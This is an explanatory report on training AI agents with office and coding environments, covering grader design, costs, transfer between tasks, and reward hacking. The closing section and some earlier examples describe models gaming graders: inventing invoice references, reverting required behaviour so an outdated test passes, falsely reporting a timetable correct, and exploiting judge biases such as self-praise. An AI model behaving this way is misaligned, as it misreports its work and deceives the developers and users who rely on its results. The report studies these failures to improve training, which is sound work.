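A grader can contain bugs, and training will reinforce whatever the grader rewards. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent that operates software through the screen, requires the grader to pass a basic test by returning 0 on the starting state and 1 on a correct finished state.

Careless wording could make even the printer rubric fail this test. Suppose the third item said only that the memo must not recommend Birch. An agent that wrote no memo would satisfy that item, so under partial scoring it would get 20% for leaving the folder untouched.

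A grader can pass the test and still be wrong if whoever wrote it misread the task in the same way as the person or model that prepared the finished state. If both forgot about tax, the grader would reject the empty folder and accept the finished one, but would then reward incorrect costs throughout training. UI-Mate reduces this risk by having one agent build the starting and finished states and another write the grader from the task specification, without seeing how the first reached its result.

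They also test the grader on two more kinds of result. It should reject a plausible but incorrect version of the finished work, such as a printer comparison with two suppliers' costs swapped. It should accept a valid result that differs from the reference, such as one with the suppliers in columns instead of rows. If a task fails, the system tries a limited number of repairs and runs all the tests again.

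*MiMo-V2.6* describes using real attempts to check graders. Models of different abilities try each office task, and a reviewing agent compares their work with the grader's verdicts, looking for criteria that reject valid solutions or accept incomplete ones. Xiaomi also adds criteria that penalise changes to unrelated files, and tests whether the grader accepts false solutions prepared to look correct. Several models judge the same item repeatedly. Disagreement suggests that the wording is ambiguous, though models can also agree on a misreading. Much of this process consists of models checking other models. The Tencent and Fudan team acknowledge that experts had only limited involvement in calibrating WorkForge's graders.

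The task also can't be too easy or too hard for the model, because reinforcement learning needs a mix of successes and failures. If the model never passes a task, the task may be too hard for that model or impossible for anyone. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a zero pass rate is acceptable only if another expert has solved it without seeing the answer. Developers may discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

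### What models learned from WorkForge

WorkForge produced 16,665 environments, each with one task, across 40 professional domains. The Tencent and Fudan team used them only for supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The team trained two Qwen models to imitate scored attempts by another model, GLM 5.3.

The Tencent and Fudan team report these scores before and after training:

| Benchmark | 35-billion-parameter base model | 27-billion-parameter model with earlier agent training |
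|---|---|---|
| GDPval, score | 45.5 → 73.6 | 79.4 → 82.4 |
| APEX-Agents, score | 5.0 → 21.3 | 25.7 → 29.9 |
| APEX-Agents, tasks passed | 0.6% → 9.2% | 12.7% → 16.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam, score | 11.4 → 28.7 | 32.7 → 33.9 |

GDPval tests models on producing professional documents and other finished products, APEX-Agents on working with workplace software, and Agents' Last Exam on long professional tasks. The GDPval figures are rubric scores on 201 text-only tasks, so they are not comparable with the win rates against human professionals that other developers report.

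Much of the base model's 28.1-point gain on GDPval may come from learning how to act as an agent at all. The 27-billion-parameter model had already learned this and gained only 3.0 points. It scored higher before learning from WorkForge than the base model did afterwards. The smaller gain is the better guide to what WorkForge might add for a developer that already has a capable agent.

The team also compared graders by training models on three sets of 1,000 attempts that scored at least 0.7 according to the programs, the judging model, or the average of the two. These models scored 14.9, 15.6 and 22.1 respectively on Agents' Last Exam, and the model trained on the set chosen by the average also scored highest on APEX-Agents. A model trained on 1,000 attempts drawn at random from the whole collection scored about 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam, so selecting with only one kind of grader seems to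 have helped very little, if at all. Perhaps programs passed correctly formatted files that contained poor reasoning, and judging models passed convincing reports with wrong numbers. Each model attempted each test task only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

The team built matched workspaces from the same blueprints, some with real files from the web and others with synthetic files written by a language model. The real workspaces had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types as the synthetic ones. But the team did not train a model on each kind and compare the results, so the comparison does not establish that a model learns more from real files.

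The team found that models did better in the harness where their training examples had been recorded. They also tested both models on APEX-Agents, a benchmark with its own harness, which neither model had trained on. The model trained on OpenClaw attempts led by 6.2 points in OpenClaw but by only 2.7 on APEX-Agents. The benchmarks also differ in content, so the smaller lead can't be attributed to the harness alone, but it is consistent with the team's suggestion that models pick up habits specific to a set of tools as well as knowledge of the work.

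Training on longer attempts seemed to help too. A model trained on 1,000 attempts of 41 to 60 turns scored 17.5 on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 13.3 for one trained on attempts of up to 20 turns. The longer attempts also contained more text, so the number of turns may not be the only cause.

### Office environments in reinforcement learning

Xiaomi and NVIDIA have both trained models with reinforcement learning in office environments. At each step of Xiaomi's training run, the model attempted 1,568 tasks, 16 times each. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, coding made up 68% of the tasks and general tool use 12%. An earlier version of the model judged whether office work met the criteria that a program could not check.

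During the run, the model improved on AutomationBench, a test of workflows across simulated business applications, though its scores fluctuated. It is unclear how much the office tasks contributed, because the model was also training on programming, design and cybersecurity. Xiaomi also ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks alone, but it compared those runs on a programming benchmark, not on AutomationBench.

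NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar mixed stage, again with 16 attempts per task, in which office and productivity workflows were one of more than a dozen kinds of training. Each kind supplied only a few of the tasks in a training batch, which limited how much the model could learn about any one of them. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, and used *distillation* to transfer their skills to the main model. The main model generates its own output, and training adjusts the model according to the probability the relevant teacher assigns to each token.

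NVIDIA finished training the software teacher with reinforcement learning, in which the model edited code repositories and earned a reward if hidden tests passed. It trained the office teacher by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's attempts at tasks from the data company AfterQuery. NVIDIA does not explain why it used different methods, but hidden tests are a cheaper and more dependable source of rewards than a judge's opinion of a report. NVIDIA chose the office tasks because they resemble GDPval, so a good GDPval score would show at most that the training transfers to similar tasks.

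### What environments cost

In interviews published in January 2026, Barber and Denain found that developers typically pay between $200 and $2,000 per task, though a few especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000. Developers pay separately for replicas of software. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, and using the $300,000 copy for 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the price of each. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence.

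The computation used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize, a company that builds environments, which estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation per task during training. A developer who saves a few hundred dollars on a badly made task could therefore waste several times that amount training on it. Many environments are still poor. One researcher at an AI laboratory complained of website copies that were hastily written with AI and too buggy to be useful.

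Finding experts is apparently easier than managing them. Interviewees said it was hard to keep contractors motivated, check their work, and make sure they had not asked a language model to write the tasks. Task writers also need experience with current models, because they have to judge which tasks will be difficult but possible for a model.

Xiaomi's spending helps explain the interest in automated construction. *MiMo-V2.6* puts the computing cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the larger of its two models, of which grading accounted for 12.7%. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $2.6 million would buy 1,300 to 13,000 tasks, enough for roughly one to eight training steps at the rate Xiaomi used them. The largest developers can afford much more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments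 in the following year.

### Which work gets an environment

These costs influence which parts of professional work agents practise. *UI-Mate* observes that large-scale production favours tasks that are cheap to set up. Short tasks in a single application accumulate, while long ones that involve several applications or recovery from errors remain scarce. The developers therefore track which skills their tasks cover and generate more tasks where there are gaps, but they can fill a gap only with tasks they know how to build and grade.

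Creating tasks also depends on the supply of material. For cybersecurity, Xiaomi trained its model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, partly because a public project supplies tens of thousands of confirmed examples and a program can check each result. WorkForge relies on publicly available files, which its developers acknowledge is a limitation for confidential work. Office productivity, data, business and finance account for 32% of WorkForge's tasks, medicine for 1.5% and logistics for 0.4%.

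In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify, which he called "verifier's law". He listed five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking it is quick, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed. A sudoku puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check. It could take years to find out whether advice about a person's diet was good, although such advice is easy to give.

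Wei also pointed out that preparation can make checking easier. Writing an answer key for a mathematics test takes effort, but anyone can then use it to mark the test quickly. Similarly, an expert can write a rubric for office work, and a judging model can apply it to every attempt without the expert being present. Rubrics have considerably widened the range of work that can be scored. No simple program could check most of the criteria for WorkForge's investment presentation. Visual design makes up 13% of the tasks in Xiaomi's run, and for open-ended designs a judging model compares the attempts to decide which look best.

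A rubric can reward only the qualities that its author thought to include and the judge can recognise. One researcher told Barber and Denain that even in programming, many solutions may pass the tests although some make better design trade-offs than others. If the grader cannot distinguish them, training does not favour the better designs.

The other limit is time. Training requires scores for thousands of attempts within a reasonable period, so the grader has to judge what exists when an attempt ends. In the printer task, it can check the costs and read the memo, but it cannot observe how often the printer will break down over the next three years, which also affects whether the firm chose well.

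## Does what is learned in one environment carry over to other work?

Reinforcement learning researchers studied this question in video games before they studied it in office work. In 2018, a team at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game that can generate an unlimited number of levels, and trained agents on fixed sets of them. The agents played familiar levels well but did noticeably worse on new ones. The gap was large with fewer than 4,000 training levels and had not closed at 16,000. In 2019, the team released Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and found that agents sometimes needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new ones as well as familiar ones. A new level of a known game is a new task in the same environment, which is the shortest of the four distances.

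DeepMind tried a remedy in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program varied the goals and rules as well as the layout. After training on millions of tasks, agents could make progress on nearly all of the held-out ones, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. These results are evidence that variety helps within one world, but every task had the same controls and physics, so XLand did not test whether agents could carry what they learned to a different world.

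These game agents began with no knowledge, whereas a language model can draw on its pretraining in a new workplace. Practice in one environment can add to that knowledge, but it can also teach habits that are harmful in others.

### From one shop to other work

Corecraft, the simulated PC parts shop, is a useful test of transfer because all the training tasks come from one company. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, for a single pass through the 1,000 training tasks. It gained 11.4 percentage points on held-out Corecraft tasks, 7.4 on τ²-Bench Retail, which is set in a different shop, and 6.8 on Toolathlon, where many tasks have nothing to do with customer support. It also gained 4.5 points, from 91.0% to 95.5%, on BFCL Parallel, which tests one component of an agent's work, writing several correct tool calls in one turn. The model could nearly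 always do this before training.

Mehta and colleagues ran the original and trained models on Toolathlon three times each. Of the 108 tasks, the number solved at least once rose from 32 to 38 after training, and the number solved every time rose from 10 to 19. Much of the gain was therefore in reliability, as in the experiments with repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Three runs are too few to show whether the original model could have solved the six additional tasks with more tries. The trained model also took more turns per task, 33.2 on average instead of 27.9.

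After training, the model passed 37.8% of Toolathlon's data analysis and finance tasks, 30.3% of its online-shop tasks, 25.9% of its code repository and server software tasks, and 13.3% of its monitoring tasks. If the model had mainly learned about shops, it might have done best on the shop tasks, but without the original model's score in each category, this order may only reflect which tasks were easier to begin with.

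The model's score in its training environment, Corecraft, poorly predicted how it compared with other models elsewhere. Training raised its score on held-out Corecraft tasks above Claude Opus 4.5's 33.5%. But on Toolathlon, the trained model ranked between Grok-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Opus.

### From office work to programming

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro that Ritchie and colleagues reported comes from a wider experiment at Surge AI, which *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, August 2026) describes in full. The researchers started with 430 tasks in 27 categories of office work, involving spreadsheets, slides, calendars, web browsers and file systems. They discarded 27 tasks that depended on restricted outside services or did not run consistently, trained on 363 and held out 40. A successful attempt typically took 30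 to 40 turns, and a program graded the final files against a list of criteria.

After imitation and reinforcement learning on these tasks, the model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, improved on all five outside benchmarks:

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
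| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |

The last two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-Bench Pro, test difficult command-line work and software engineering. The training tasks included no software engineering, yet the model gained about 42 of the 731 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, too many to explain easily by luck in the choice of test tasks. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was only two or three of 89 tasks and could well be chance.

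Mehta and colleagues also examined how the model's behaviour changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5% before training. It added an average of 112 lines per task, down from 416, and spent less effort retrieving information it had already seen. Smaller edits are not always better, but the trained model's edits also overlapped more with the files changed in the reference solutions.

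Similar changes appeared in office work and in code. In one office task, the agent had to choose only courses numbered in the 2000s. The original model identified this rule, broke it while fixing a separate problem with the number of credits, and then reported that the timetable was correct. In a programming task, an outdated test checked for the software's old behaviour. The original model made the test pass by restoring the behaviour it had been told to change, while the trained model identified the test as out of date. In both cases, the original model broke the main requirement while fixing a smaller problem, a mistake people also make in most occupations.

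These examples overstate the improvement because the researchers concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. The figures for tests and edits cover all 731 pairs of runs, so they do not have this bias.

### How far the Surge results can be trusted

Surge AI sells environments, and its own staff designed, ran and reported both experiments. They disclose the office paper's weaknesses, but those weaknesses affect how much can be attributed to reinforcement learning.

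The office experiment was a single run that tested only the final model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from imitation. Copying Kimi K2.6's high-scoring attempts could already have taught the model habits such as checking the result. The Corecraft paper describes no imitation stage, so its smaller set of results is better evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

The office tasks were also close to one of the benchmarks, Toolathlon. Mehta and colleagues took inspiration from it and reused some of its tool software, though none of its tasks or graders, so their model had already used some of its tools in training. The 9.6-point gain on Toolathlon therefore falls somewhere between transfer to a new task in the same environment and transfer to a new environment. Toolathlon was closer to this model's training than to Corecraft's.

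The reward depended partly on effort. When an attempt met fewer than half the criteria, the training program also calculated an effort score: 0.05 for each tool call up to six, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. The reward was the effort score or the share of criteria met, whichever was higher. An attempt that met 20% of the criteria after two tool calls and then stopped would receive 0.20. Training would favour an attempt that met none of the criteria but made six calls with several tools and ended normally, because it would receive 0.40.

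Mehta and colleagues used this rule because the model rarely succeeded at first. When it made four attempts at each task, at least one attempt met every criterion on only 16.8% of tasks. But the rule may have simply taught the model to keep trying and finish, which would raise scores on many benchmarks. On Toolathlon's office tasks, the trained model scored 16.5%, while the original model had scored 0% in an earlier evaluation. Persistence is less likely to explain everything on SWE-Bench Pro, where the trained model looked things up slightly less often than before and no part of the reward referred to running tests. The team did not run an experiment without the effort score, which would help settle the matter.

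When the team continued reinforcement learning for a second and third pass through the same 363 tasks, performance stopped improving and then declined. They suggest that the model had overfitted, as the CoinRun agents did, and that more varied tasks would have helped more than repetition. However, an overfitted model normally keeps improving at its training tasks while getting worse at others. Here the training reward also fell, so training may instead have become unstable.

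### When practice helps in one place and hurts in another

The Surge experiments each used one collection of training tasks, so they cannot show which kinds of practice carry over best. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, with no imitation stage, to train a separate copy of the same model in each of five environments. They then tested every copy in all five. In WebShop, the agent uses a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it makes items in a game like Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores described in text, and in BabyAI it moves through a simple grid.

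The table shows how many points each copy of a 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost compared with the original:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
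| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The copies gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where they had trained and 3.4 points in the others. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of a training environment with a different test environment, and fell in the other five. Practice carried over easily within an environment. A copy that trained only on the easier WebShop tasks improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the harder ones.

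The largest gain between environments was from SearchQA, where the model answers trivia questions using a search engine, to WebShop, where it shops online. Both tasks depend on searching well. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked the relevant information out of the results.

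The largest loss was in the transfer from BabyAI to WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to rely on it. Without the list, it often failed to produce a valid action. A simulated office could create a similar reliance if it guided the agent more than real software does. The models trained on WorkForge may have developed a milder form of this dependence, since they did better in the harness where their examples had been recorded.

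Some environments were also harder to transfer to than others. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so an agent with the wrong habits from earlier training gets no hint about how to correct them. By contrast, every copy trained elsewhere improved on BabyAI, even the one that had practised household chores. Perhaps any practice at acting, reading the result and acting again helps on BabyAI.

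Xi and colleagues then trained models in one environment after another. A model that moved from WebShop to TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained there alone, and its WebShop score barely fell, from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. A developer can therefore add environments without losing much of what the model learned in earlier ones, at least at this scale. But adding an environment can still hurt performance in one the model has never practised. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

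The experiment used small models in simple environments, mostly games. It is better evidence about why transfer varies than about how much transfer to expect in an office agent.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Written questions let researchers test far transfer across many more subjects, but they give the model no environment to act in. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models trained with reinforcement learning against their starting models. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the areas a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

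Results varied widely around the averages. Outside their training areas, 12 models got worse and six got better, with changes ranging from −27.9 to +24.3 points. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the areas they had trained on, so some of the losses may reflect poor training runs rather than a general limit on transfer.

Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that avoids this problem. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, programming, or questions that require specialist knowledge. None of the copies improved significantly on the other two areas taken together, and the copies trained on mathematics and programming got significantly worse. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar areas widened as training on mathematics continued, then levelled off.

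The effect of the mathematics training depended on the starting model. It lowered the first model's score outside mathematics by 1.8 points but raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's by 1.4 points.

Gains carried over between some areas. Among the 18 existing models, those trained only on programming improved by an average of 15.4 points on mathematics. But models trained on mathematics, programming or both fell by 0.3 points on questions requiring specialist knowledge. Hu and colleagues think this is because mathematics and code follow strict logical steps, while a legal or medical question may involve conflicting evidence and vague language. If they are right, training on easily scored work such as mathematics and code would help least with the work that is hardest to score.

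Some scores don't measure reasoning well. One finance model fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark whose questions have only three possible answers. Guessing would have scored far higher, so both versions probably failed to answer in the expected format.

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtained a more favourable result by training models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They then tested the models on science questions and other subjects. Across three such benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2%, compared with 44.7% for a standard version without the interpreter. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.0% and 51.8%.

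Access to the interpreter alone did not produce this gain. The standard 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.7% with the interpreter, lower than its score without it. Practice on mathematics seems to have taught the trained model when and how to use the interpreter, and this skill was also useful for problems such as calculating gas pressures in a chemical reaction. Three other models that learned to use code on mathematics problems scored between 48.9% and 52.1%, so the effect does not depend on the method Chen and colleagues proposed.

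Their comparison measures the gain less precisely than it appears to, because the standard versions had received general instruction training and the new models started from versions without it. The subjects tested also favoured models that could use a Python interpreter, since many of the questions required calculation. Hu and colleagues tested legal interpretation, where Python is much less useful. The two studies are compatible if skill with a tool carries over to other work that needs it, but reasoning habits from mathematics do not carry over to subjects that need a different kind of reasoning. Many office jobs use the same few tools, such as spreadsheets, search and email, which is a reason to expect more transfer between them than between mathematics and law.

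### More environments

The CoinRun experiments suggest that training on more environments improves transfer. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) cite those experiments to argue that narrow tasks limit what agents can learn through reinforcement learning. They used a language model to turn programming problems into about 13,000 small environments with more than 80,000 tasks. In one environment, the agent has to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list that it cannot see, looking up one position at a time. The agent never writes code and only calls tools, an average of 44 times in a correct solution.

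Training in CodeGym improved a 32-billion-parameter model's performance on retail and household tasks, though CodeGym contains neither. The model's score rose from 41.4% to 54.4% on the retail section of τ-Bench, a predecessor of τ²-Bench, and from 66.8% to 80.8% on ALFWorld. Its average across six tests outside CodeGym rose from 42.3 to 49.6. It improved far more on CodeGym environments it had not seen, from 30.1 to 81.0.

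Training also lowered some scores, by one point on τ²-Bench for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points on logic puzzles for a model already trained for long reasoning. Du and colleagues say that larger models benefited more. The average gain rose from 2.8 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.3 at 32 billion. It was only 4.1 at 72 billion, but that model trained for half as many steps.

A comparison with the five-environment experiment supports the case for variety. Both teams started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on ALFWorld. Training on CodeGym raised the model's score by 7.7 points. In the five-environment experiment, training in any one of the four environments other than ALFWorld changed the score by −9.8 to +4.9 points. The comparison is only suggestive because the two teams set up the test differently, and the original model scored 43.6 in one setup and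 26.6 in the other.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, chose fewer but richer environments, generating 1,000 simulations of everyday situations with an average of 35 tools each, compared with six or seven in CodeGym. A database holds each simulation's state and ordinary code determines what an action does, so the results are more consistent than when a language model simulates the environment. They report strong generalisation on three benchmarks after training only in these synthetic environments, which counts as transfer at least to new environments.

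How much training carries over to other work depends on the choice of tasks as well as their number. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that needed between 10 and 256 tool calls and at least four different tools, and that an untrained model solved no more than a quarter of the time. Training on these tasks raised scores on outside tests by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the unfiltered collection with the same settings. Filtering therefore added 3.4 points, almost as much as training on the unfiltered tasks did.

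The CodeGym study also compared reinforcement learning with imitation. Copying ideal solutions raised the model's score on new CodeGym environments to 65.6 but slightly lowered its average on outside tests, from 42.3 to 41.3. Copying 10,000 successful attempts by a stronger model raised the outside average to 47.9, close to the 49.6 from reinforcement learning. Surge AI used this second kind of copying in its office experiment. If the copying was as effective there, it could account for most of the gain in programming.

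### Variety and realism

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, examined more closely what makes practice carry over. They trained models only on programming and only to imitate successful attempts, so their findings may not all apply to reinforcement learning. They designed four exercises, such as finding the function in a large codebase that matches a description and adding a comment to it. None of the exercises involved fixing a reported problem or writing tests for existing software. After training on about 4,500 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 7.0% to 32.4% on a benchmark of fixing reported problems and from 9.0% to 16.9% on a benchmark of writing tests.

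Training on one coding task did not always improve performance on a related one. Xie and colleagues tested models trained on three existing collections of attempts to fix problems in code. All three got better at fixing problems, but two got worse at writing tests, with scores falling from 9.0% to 4.4% and 2.8%. The collections used to train those two came from 10 and 11 codebases. The third collection came from 128 codebases, and the model trained on it improved slightly at writing tests, to 10.6%, though that collection was also larger.

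In a controlled comparison with 500 training attempts in each case, a model that practised on 500 different codebases also did better than one that practised on seven. Training on the 12 codebases used in the test brought no advantage. If the same holds for office work, an agent may learn more from one task at each of many simulated companies than from hundreds of tasks at a single company, and it may not need to practise on copies of its future employer's files. But these comparisons used a test of only 50 fairly easy problems.

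Mehta and colleagues argue that two tasks with different tools and file types may exercise the same ability, such as keeping to a requirement while fixing a smaller problem. A collection of hundreds of tasks could therefore look diverse but train only one or two abilities. The researchers recommend choosing tasks by the mistakes they lead to. This is plausible given their results, but they have not yet tested it.

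Opinions differ most about whether training environments need to be realistic. Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer from Corecraft to varied and demanding tasks, expert-written rubrics, and workflows that resemble those of real companies. But they trained in only one version of Corecraft, so they did not test whether a simpler or less realistic one would work as well. CodeGym is a strong counterexample to any claim that realism is necessary. Its tasks, such as finding a number in a hidden list, look nothing like customer service, yet training on them produced a larger gain on one retail benchmark than Corecraft did on another. The models and benchmarks differed, so this does not show that CodeGym is the better training environment.

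Hybrid-Gym's experiments suggest that training carries over better when the exercises require the same actions as the real work. The exercises were artificial, but the agent had to explore a real codebase and edit a file, as it would when fixing a problem. When Xie and colleagues changed an exercise so that the agent described its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file, most of the benefit disappeared. Ordinary programming puzzles also helped little, even when the researchers placed them inside a dummy codebase to resemble the real work.

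Even the layout of the examples affected what a model learned. One stronger model often put its reasoning and actions in separate turns, and a model trained to copy it learned to reason without ever calling a tool. The same examples worked once the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed. Appearance and setting seem to matter less than whether practice requires the same steps, in the same form, as the later work. An environment for training office agents could still be useful if its company history were implausible, but probably not if its file system were simplified.

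### Where the results fall on the four distances

Sorting the results by how much the tested work differs from the training environment gives a rough idea of how much training helps with less similar work. The changes are in percentage points and come from different tests and models, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Distance | Training and test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| New task in the same environment | Mehta and colleagues: Corecraft | +11.4 |
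| | Mehta and colleagues: office tasks | +17.5 |
| | Xi and colleagues: average of five environments | +41.5 |
| New environment for similar work | Mehta and colleagues: Corecraft to another shop | +7.4 |
| | Du and colleagues: CodeGym to new CodeGym environments | +50.9 |
| | Xie and colleagues: coding exercises to fixing problems | +25.4 |
| Far transfer | Mehta and colleagues: office tasks to software engineering | +5.8 |
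| | Du and colleagues: CodeGym to retail customer service | +13.0 |
| | Xi and colleagues: average across unfamiliar environments | +3.4 |
| | Chen and colleagues: mathematics with a tool to other subjects | about +8.5 |
| | Hu and colleagues: average outside the training areas | −3.2 |
| Whole job | None | – |

Gains are usually smaller further down the table, but the kind of work doesn't reliably predict how well practice will transfer. Fixing software and writing tests for it are parts of the same occupation, yet practice at one sometimes made models worse at the other. Practice on trivia questions helped with shopping because both required good searches. Developers can predict transfer better by comparing the steps, tools and feedback in two kinds of work than by comparing job titles.

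These experiments showed modest far transfer, and the models started from low scores. The model trained on office tasks still failed nearly three quarters of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro. The experiments used open models, most of them well behind the strongest available, and a model that has already learned to act as an agent may gain less from the same practice. For example, the 27-billion-parameter model trained on WorkForge improved much less than the model without earlier agent training.

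None of the experiments tested a whole job. Some of the habits they found, such as checking results and keeping to the original requirement, would be valuable to any employer. But in every test, someone else had already decided what the agent should do, and its responsibility ended when it submitted the result.

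## What do agents learn when the score and the work come apart?

In the transfer experiments, training strengthened whatever behavior raised the score. That behavior is usually good work, because developers build graders to reward it. But a grader can only measure a stand-in for the work, such as a passing test or a file with the right columns, and an agent can sometimes improve the stand-in without doing the work. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without accomplishing what the developer wanted to measure, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

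### A shortcut that beats honest work

Suppose an agent has to match 40 supplier invoices with payments on a firm's bank statement and enter a payment reference for each. The score is the share of invoices that have a reference. The grader's designer assumed that the firm had paid all 40, but it had paid only 37. An agent that enters 37 references and reports the other three invoices as unpaid scores 0.925, while one that invents the three missing references scores 1.0.

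If three of four attempts are honest and the fourth invents references and scores higher, GRPO gives the invention an advantage of +1.73 and each honest attempt −0.58. The honest attempts would have received the same −0.58 if they had failed completely, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small when scores are close together. Inventing references therefore becomes more common. When half the attempts contain invented references, the advantages are +1 and −1. When all of them do, every advantage is zero, so the scores no longer move the model back towards honest work.

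This grader is faulty because it checks only that each reference exists. A better program would look up every reference on the bank statement, but the agent could still enter a genuine reference twice, once for the invoice it paid and once for an unpaid invoice of the same amount. If the rubric doesn't cover duplicates, it is incomplete, and applying it more accurately will not help. The developer might also ask a judging model to read the agent's covering note, but the judge might give credit without checking if the note confidently states that all 40 invoices reconcile.

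Faulty graders and environments that expose the answer are a familiar problem in programming. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might search for a published solution or find the fix in a later version of the code repository. In both cases the code would pass the tests.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Many office tasks need a model to judge the work, and the quality of that judge makes a large difference to what the agent learns. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward came from a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three frontier models that took no part in the training then judged the same answers against the same criteria.

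Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. With the weaker judge, the three outside judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the start of medical training and 65% at the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. If the outside judges were right, most of the apparent progress late in training was not real. With the stronger judge, they rejected 15% to 28% of new credits, and the share did not grow during training.

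The model trained with the cheap judge also got worse on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising during that time, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

The two judges made similar mistakes, though the cheap one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, when it implied a required claim without stating it, or when it merely covered the right topic. Such a judge might credit the invoice agent with identifying the unpaid invoices because its note contained a paragraph about them.

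In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a known weakness into the scoring to see whether a model would learn to exploit it. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself. The researchers recorded the two scores separately to see when a 4-billion-parameter model began to collect the bonus without improving its answers. It did so in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to find a feature sooner if good answers already contained it.

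The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. When the researchers trained models to follow instructions instead, the self-praise bonus reduced the score on a strict test of that skill from 33.3 to 23.7. Yet on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a model, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge happens to give higher scores to the behavior that the self-praising model learned. Using one model to check another's judgments can therefore miss a weakness that they share.

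The experiment shows that a model can find a bias without anyone telling it that the bias exists. The bonus was deliberately large, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges' biases would have the same effect.

### Rubrics that leave things out

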